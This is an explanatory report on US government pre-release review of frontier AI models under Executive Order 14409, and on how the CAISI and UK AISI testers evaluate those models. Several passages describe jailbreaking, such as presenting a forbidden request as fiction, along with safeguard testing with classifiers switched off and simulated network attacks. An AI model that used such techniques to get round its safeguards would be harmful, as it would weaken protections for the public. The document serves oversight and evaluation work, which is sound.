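# Government Review of AI Models Before Release, and Its Use as Leverage over Developers

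## What pre-release review is and how it began in the United States

Pre-release review is a government body's examination of an AI model before its developer makes it generally available. In practice it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. American officials first arranged to test such models in 2024, by agreement with two developers. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a standing scheme for the government to see the most capable models before release. The scheme is formally voluntary, but that summer the government held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, for about two to three weeks each.

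### The finished model and its release

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the nodes in the model's network influence one another. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, divides development into stages. A developer collects and cleans data, then runs it through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This stage, pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower examples and on feedback about its answers. Engineers then connect it to other software, such as a chat window, and put it on sale.

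Reviewers treat a model as finished when post-training has ended and the developer would otherwise release it. This cutoff is somewhat artificial, because developers alternate between post-training and testing and keep adjusting a model after release, so a reviewer examines only one version of it.

Training also produces abilities that a developer would rather not sell to everyone. A model that can find software flaws for owners to fix can also find them for thieves. Developers therefore add safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by using separate filters to scan its inputs and outputs. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic launched two products of the same class at once in June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against hacking infrastructure and questions on sensitive biology. Mythos 5,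 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had some of those safeguards lifted.

Users can bypass a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had become better at resisting such attempts but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. So a reviewer has to test both how well the safeguards work and what the model can do without them.

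How far anyone can correct a mistake after release depends on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls or rents from a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch how people use it, quickly tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host, but nobody can delete the copies on private machines, and a user with modest skill can remove a copy's safeguards by retraining it. The last chance to block such a model is therefore before its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists among its priorities pre-release testing for the worst misuse, including misuse by people who deliberately retrain the model to do harm.

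The case for checking models before release is weaker for hosted models, because the developer can always withdraw them. But withdrawing a model does not erase users' knowledge of the software flaws they found with it, or remove the copycat models that rivals trained on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Withdrawal also hurts every customer who has built a product on the model. A delay mostly affects the developer, who loses some weeks of sales, although defenders also go without the model during that time.

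Release is a convenient point for review, but a review at that point doesn't cover every risk. Companies use new models internally before selling them, and outsiders see little of that use. Thieves might also copy an unreleased model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025. Holding back one company's model gains only limited time, since *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put leading open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The value of a hold therefore depends a good deal on what defenders do while it lasts.

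### Testing, asking, licensing and recalling

News reports in 2026 used words like "vetting" and "approval" for four different acts. These acts differ in what the government does and, more importantly, in what happens to a developer that refuses.

| Act | What the government does | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | Examines a model that the developer hands over voluntarily | No legal penalty; the developer can release the model anyway |
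| Request to wait | Asks the developer to delay a release or limit its customers | No legal penalty, though officials may have other ways to press |
| Licence requirement | Forbids an act, such as release or export, without prior permission | The developer breaks the law |
| Recall | Orders the developer to withdraw a model that customers already use | The developer breaks the law |

In testing by agreement, the testers can only report their findings to the developer and the rest of the government, so a model that does badly can still go on sale the next day. A request to wait is the hardest of the four for outsiders to detect, because it may be just a phone call. A recall works only on hosted models, for the reason given above.

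An export licence requirement can also force a recall. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled technology to foreign countries or people, so it appears narrower than a licence to release. But if officials suddenly require one for a model already on sale around the world, the developer may have to withdraw it. The first US recall happened this way, within weeks of the June order. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service described this as an approach lawmakers might weigh against the voluntary scheme.

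### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests. The order did not have the government run independent tests, as Axios clarified in a correction to *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). However, Biden's administration did create a body that could run them, the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards.

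The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests models by agreement. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They did not cover the other frontier developers or include a promise to publish results.

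Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he condemned the "censorship and regulations" that officials had imposed "under the guise of national security". The tasks listed for CAISI were less of a break with the institute's past. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and serve as industry's main contact in the government.

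The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's core work as largely unchanged. Testing by agreement probably survived the change to a government so hostile to regulation because it imposed no obligations. Its voluntary nature also made it fragile, and as of May 2026 Congress had not given the centre a permanent basis in law.

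### Mythos

Anthropic's decision not to sell one of its models changed the administration's mind. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

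Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software first. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. No official had required this staged release, a launch that begins with a few approved customers. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials beforehand (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). They included staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian federal networks.

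Relations between Anthropic and the government were bad at the time. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, was using Mythos.

At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it objected to the company's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120. *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, in The Next Web, reports that officials feared misuse, especially because a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day it was announced. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 customers without slowing the government's own use. This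 second reason is odd for a safety measure, since it concerns the service the government receives as a customer. Anthropic told Axios, for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

About five weeks later, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had objected to (9to5Mac, 2026). It credited "close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry and the government. It is not public whether Anthropic waited because of the objection or would have needed the five weeks anyway. This uncertainty is usual when a government requests a delay instead of ordering one, because no document gives the delay's date, reason or end.

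### The May agreements

By early May the White House was discussing a more formal process. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy, met with technology companies and trade groups and was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), listed other ideas under discussion, from a formal government review of all new models to a system that gave officials first access but no power to block a release.

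On 5 May, in the middle of these talks, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Five developers now took part, but Meta did not.

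The next day Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, described a much stronger measure than testing by agreement. He said the White House was studying an order under which future models would be released after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). This would amount to a licence requirement, since a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

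### The order that Trump pulled and then signed

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) examines a leaked draft of the text that reached the president's desk. Most of the draft was about defending the government's own networks. Under Section 3, on models, agencies would design a voluntary framework that had little in common with drug approval. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, could give the government and selected "trusted partners" early access. The NSA would lead the classified testing that set the threshold. The Treasury, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, had been heavily involved in the response to Mythos, would run a clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA, ONCD and NIST would help shape the scheme. The drafters also wrote that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,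 or permitting requirement".

The window for government access was up to 90 days. Press accounts, including CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, generally counted those days back from public release. The drafters counted them back from the earlier release to the other trusted partners, so if a developer used the whole window, public release could have come more than 90 days after government access began.

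The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing of the order on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on planes. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had called the president that morning. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk and Meta's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build the kind of model in question, also lobbied against the order. Trump said he thought it "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*) and expressed concern about the American lead over China.

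Sacks reportedly passed on a fear common in the industry, that voluntary review would become a licence in all but name. Frazier and Rozenshtein took the worry seriously, accepting that a company that takes part releases its models later than one that does not, that CAISI might lack the staff (one critic had counted six model releases in a recent three months), and that officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others. They still thought the order worth signing because, they argued, the government would otherwise get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The objection to the Mythos expansion three weeks earlier fits that description rather well. By contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on Trump's side of politics had just urged him to make testing mandatory.

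Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was a shorter window, cut from 90 days to 30. The disclaimer about licensing stayed, and reactions split over how much it meant. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the drafters did not specify what would happen to a developer that did not take part. In the official text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the disclaimer covers only Section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws, including export control.

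## Deciding which models are reviewed and handing one over

The rules for pre-release review take up fewer than 400 words of Executive Order 14409. In Section 3, Trump gave three departments 60 days to build a test for models and design a procedure around it. The departments were the Treasury, Homeland Security acting through CISA, and Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA. The White House and the Commerce Department had a consulting role. The order mentions NIST but not CAISI, which is part of NIST.

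### The test and the threshold

The agencies had to create a classified benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and pick the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. A hacking benchmark might count how many flaws a model finds in a large program, or how often it turns a known flaw into a working attack. Officials keep the tasks and the threshold secret and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model.

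The director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The text in the Federal Register leaves it a little unclear whether the director decides which models are covered or only sets the threshold. The words "such a determination" follow a clause about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director does only that, and any official with the scores could say on which side of the threshold a model falls. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) links the director's decision to the designation of models, and the drafters probably did mean the director to do both. The difference matters to a developer whose model scores close to the threshold, because it determines whether designation depends only on the score or also on someone's judgment.

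The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at virology would fall outside the order. The government would see such a model early only under CAISI's separate agreements with developers.

Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell on its own whether its model meets it. Section 3 therefore lets the developer ask the government, even while the model is under development. A company whose model finds flaws as well as Claude Mythos Preview did can probably expect a yes, since Mythos prompted the order. The drafters did not specify whether the NSA could designate a model that nobody had submitted.

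### Thirty days before which release

Once a model counts as covered, the order lets its developer give the government access to it for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Selected customers come next and the public last. The 90-day version used the same method of counting. News reports usually describe the period as the 30 days before public release, as CNN did in a story that ran as 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies*. AFP, in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, also dropped the "up to", turning a maximum into a fixed period.

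For example, a developer might want to launch on 1 October, after a two-week preview for trusted partners, and might give the government the full 30 days.

| Reading | Government access begins | Partners get the model | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order's wording | 18 August | 17 September | 1 October |
| The usual press version | 1 September | 17 September | 1 October |

The order limits the length of the government's review but not of the preview that follows, and a model launches publicly only after both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was in preview for 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July 2026. A developer that used the full 30-day review window and then ran a 13-day preview would launch 43 days after handing its model over. A launch team that relied on newspaper accounts of the timeline would start about two weeks late, which would shorten the government's time with the model before the preview.

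Some of those 43 days may not delay the release. Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and a company that would have run a preview anyway loses no time by it. The window can also overlap with the developer's last weeks of work if it hands over a version that its engineers are still refining, whereas waiting until the model is finished delays the release by the full window.

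The 30-day provision leaves several practical matters open. It sets no minimum period, so a developer can offer a week. The 30 days are counted back from the date on which the developer "plans" to release, and that date can slip. The provision does not say what happens if the testers are still working on day 30, and no clause extends the window or treats an expired one as a pass. On paper the developer can go ahead, because it never needed permission. If a developer wants no preview, the 30 days presumably run back from the public launch.

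### Confidentiality and the licensing disclaimer

The developer is handing over what may be its most valuable asset, so the drafters attached conditions to the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A foreign intelligence service could break into the computers on which the testers run the model. An employee could copy the weights or tell a rival what is coming and when. The NSA carries out hacking operations as well as testing models, and it was already using Mythos in the spring. Without limits on use, a model that a company had supplied for testing could end up in operations that the company never agreed to or charged for.

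The order qualifies the whole list with the word "appropriate" and leaves the details to the framework. It also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a careful developer would want these terms in a signed agreement before handing anything over.

The disclaimer about licensing at the end of Section 3 is partly political, since fear of a licence in all but name had helped to sink the May signing. The other reason is legal, because Trump probably lacked the power to require licences by order alone. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that a president can create a permit requirement only if an existing statute allows it or Congress passes a new one. Trump cited no such statute, and courts would quickly block a scheme that lacked one.

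It did less to settle whether companies can really refuse. A legal summary on Mondaq warned that taking part could become nearly compulsory, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, forcing the company to withdraw them from all users. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats this as an implicit threat to every developer with a new model.

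### The August framework

The 60-day deadline was 1 August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House met it, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials briefed company staff on the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies among the attendees. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders have had to rely on what people who were briefed told reporters.

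Most of the detail comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). According to its sources, a covered frontier model must be closed (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk.

These conditions differ from the order's, which covers any model with a high enough hacking score. As models improve, a fixed threshold would cover more of them every few months, including cheap ones. The "state of the art" standard rises as the field advances, so a model that meets it at launch may be ordinary a year later, and the number of covered models should stay small. But "national security risks" is broader than hacking and could bring in the virology model that the benchmark misses. How officials combine the two definitions is not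 public.

At about the same time, Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on top-tier American products and exclude open-weight models. Axios added that an explicit clause prevents the framework from restricting open models after their release. The exemption exists only in the framework, since the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Officials could therefore drop the exemption without a new order, and *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told the companies they might do so.

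On safety grounds the exemption seems backwards, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The best defence of the exemption is that open models are less capable, as Politico's reporters also noted. But the leading open models have trailed closed ones by less than a year. If that lag holds, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos would arrive by about spring 2027.

Officials have not publicly explained why they exempted open models. AFP thought they probably wanted to help the United States compete with China, whose leading developers mostly publish their weights. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said a voluntary American scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Chinese developers indeed have no reason to volunteer, but that doesn't explain why American developers of open models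 should also be exempt. The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought the administration feared an oligopoly of closed developers more than Chinese competition. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had staff at the 4 August meeting, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seen Trump the week before. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) mentioned both facts without reporting a link to the exemption.

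Axios also reported that models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. It did not say whose employees. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) took this to mean the AI companies' own staff. That would reduce the risks of internal use, but it would burden the companies far more than a late launch, because their engineers use their new models every day. The limits more likely apply to government staff, since the order lists protection against insider risk among the safeguards for government access, and the logs and secure storage serve the same purpose. A developer should get this settled in writing before the 30 days begin.

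Various officials conduct the review together, with no single office in charge. Before the 4 August meeting, people at the AI companies told CNN that the administration had not named someone to lead its dealings with them. It is also unclear whether a developer may show a covered model to a foreign government body, such as UK AISI, during the process. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unresolved in mid-October.

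### The developer's choices

A company that asks early whether its model is covered can schedule the window and the preview and give customers a realistic date. Axios reported that companies wanted this clarity. But post-training and better tools can raise a model's hacking skill considerably, so an early "no" may not hold. Asking early also reveals to officials what the company is building and roughly when it will be ready. If the company waits until the model is nearly finished, it gets a firmer answer, but a "yes" can add 30 days to a launch it has already announced. It probably makes sense to ask early and expect to ask again.

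The developer can still decline to share the model after a "yes", and the order sets no penalty for refusing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither side has to publish the results or even say whether a company took part, so customers may be unable to tell a reviewed model from one whose developer refused. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

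A company that declines loses its say in which trusted partners get the model early, and it may also lose sales. Trump's order also tells CISA to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and a developer on good terms with the reviewers is better placed to supply them. One of Axios' sources said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In practice, a company makes much of the decision to share a model when it decides to ask whether the model is covered. Declining after that is especially awkward, because officials then know that a model above their threshold is about to go on sale without a review.

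The version a company hands over largely determines whether the review delays its launch. If engineers hand over a version 30 days before they expect to finish post-training, the launch date doesn't move, but the testers examine a model that customers will never use. If the company hands over the finished model, the results apply more directly to the product, but the launch slips by up to 30 days. At the August meeting, according to Axios, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible. That is sensible for testing, but it means the developer bears the delay. The order contains no rule on whether the review period restarts if the company changes the model partway through, perhaps to fix something the testers found.

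The company also has to settle whether "access" means giving the testers accounts on its own servers or a copy of the weights to run on government machines. A developer worried about theft would prefer accounts, but NSA testers would presumably prefer a copy, since otherwise the developer could see any classified questions they typed in.

### The dispute over secrecy

Few critics object to keeping the benchmark secret, since publishing its hacking tasks would let developers train for the test and show foreign governments what the NSA considers difficult. The dispute is over the rest of the framework, because Trump ordered secrecy for the benchmark but not for the procedure around it. When Axios raised this, a White House official answered that some things may be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reported two further defences, national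 security and the fact that the document would keep changing. A Semafor columnist gave a kinder explanation than any official had, that the government had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On that view, early access is mainly useful as a head start on new ways to attack and defend computers, which any government would keep private.

The objections came from both left and right. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". On 9 September two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent Trump a letter with 26 other signatories, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition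 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may have to withhold some portions, but calls for the release of the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own law. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

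The point about smaller companies is a little weaker than it sounds, because most of them build models the framework would leave out anyway. It is strongest for a closed developer that is catching up with the leaders and has never had a briefing, because it cannot tell whether its next model will qualify or what terms it would be accepting.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also points to export controls as a precedent for a compromise. For decades the government has published technical thresholds for these controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while classifying its methods of assessment. Officials could do the same for AI with a rough public screen that tells developers when to expect a review. Hacking skill is much harder to measure than key length, so the screen would catch some models that didn't need a review and miss some that did, but it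 would still be better than developers having to ask. The administration's reasons for secrecy seem even weaker for the review procedure, since a foreign hacker gains almost nothing from learning how long a review lasts or who makes the decision.

Five Democratic senators had already asked for much of this on 3 August, the day before officials met the companies. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they asked which standards and legal authorities the administration uses to restrict a model, and how a company could respond with technical evidence or appeal. They gave the administration 30 days to answer.

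On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. ONCD replied ten days later that the request would take more than 20 days because the office had limited resources to search for the records, according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed. The group sued ONCD and three other agencies on 1 September. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it objected that officials were applying the framework in secret under "unknown legal authorities" while two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Allen (2026) wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group's distrust comes from this administration's use of regulatory power to play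 companies off against one another and its retaliation against AI companies.

The government answered on 30 October, withholding all 30 records listed in its index, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through that index. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page Word file dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government withheld these partly because the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason to redact the names but a less obvious one for withholding the messages in full. The last record, which the government offered as its answer on legal authority, is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final text.

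The government withheld the framework partly on the ground that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That exemption protects properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August remark about unclassified material. The official may have meant only parts of the document, or someone may have classified it later. The government also claimed the exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed his own request in August, had already called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records". The court may have to decide whether seven pages that officials now apply to companies still count as internal advice. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

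## What the testers do with the model

The framework and the NSA's benchmark are secret, so the best guide to what happens during the review window is the published work of CAISI and UK AISI, which use much the same methods and sometimes test a model together. Their testers agree with the developer on which version of the model they will get and which protections to switch off. They measure its abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, attack its safeguards, and send their findings to the developer.

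### Access, tools and budgets

To measure what a model can do, testers ask the developer to switch off its classifiers, which are filters separate from the model's own trained refusals. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the classifiers off but the trained refusals in place. A model that refuses a step in a hacking task scores the same as one that can't do it, so the results may slightly understate the models' skill. CAISI switched the classifiers back on when it tested safeguards, because it then wanted to test the version the public gets.

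CAISI accessed the American models through cloud service accounts and ran only the open-weight Chinese models on its own servers. Developers apparently don't have to hand over their weights, at least for unclassified work.

Testers also put the model in a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, so that it can try something, see it fail and try again. CAISI and UK AISI both use Inspect, a free toolkit that UK AISI wrote. They also cap the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model can read and write. CAISI allowed one million per hacking puzzle, using a weighted count in which tokens the model reads count for much less than tokens it writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million on its largest simulations.

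Much less is public about the classified work, but the gaps in the unclassified tests suggest why testers need it. CAISI's published biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. Checking that takes people who know how real weapons work, and they could hardly publish the correct answers. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no test on chemical weapons, although CAISI's remit includes them.

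The developer decides which of the testers' findings to act on and how many to publish. Often the only public record of them is a passage in the system card, the safety document that a company issues with a new model. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. That is weak evidence about the American testers' skill, since they may have reported flaws that the companies left out. Findings from one round of testing can also help with the next model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September, says the company checked it against jailbreaks from earlier testing.

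### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI tested it only after release, but the evaluation gives the fullest recent account of how the centre works. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with models including Claude Mythos Preview and two models on public sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The hardest hacking test was ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit at 16 stages, from crashing the program to running its own code on the machine. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string. The other tests cover programming,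 science and mathematics. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
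| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Mythos Preview was far ahead at building attacks, but GPT-5.5 solved more of the puzzles. Anyone setting a single threshold for hacking skill, as the NSA does, must decide how much each ability counts. All the models answer nearly every science question correctly, so those questions barely distinguish between them.

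PortBench is useful because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained on the answers. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. A similar gap appeared in the spring with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. It was level with American models about two months old by its developer's own figures, but CAISI (2026), which had fixed its list of tests in advance, placed it about eight months behind.

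CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to get a date like that out of many separate scores. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI used this method and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

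The safeguard tests gave mixed results. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any ill intent, it never refused. The first test alone would have made the safeguards look fairly good. In biology, the model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

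A few weeks later the two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. In it they gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, against 21.4 in CAISI's own earlier assessment. The standard error on the earlier figure was only 0.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the testers had probably changed something in the set-up. A difference of that size doesn't matter when one model scores twice as high as another, but it would matter a lot to a developer whose model sat close to a fixed threshold.

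### UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview

UK AISI relies more on long simulated attacks. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, its testers first gave the model capture-the-flag tasks at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

They then ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office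 part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

The testers' simulated networks have no defenders and little security software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but that they could not tell whether it would get through a well-defended one.

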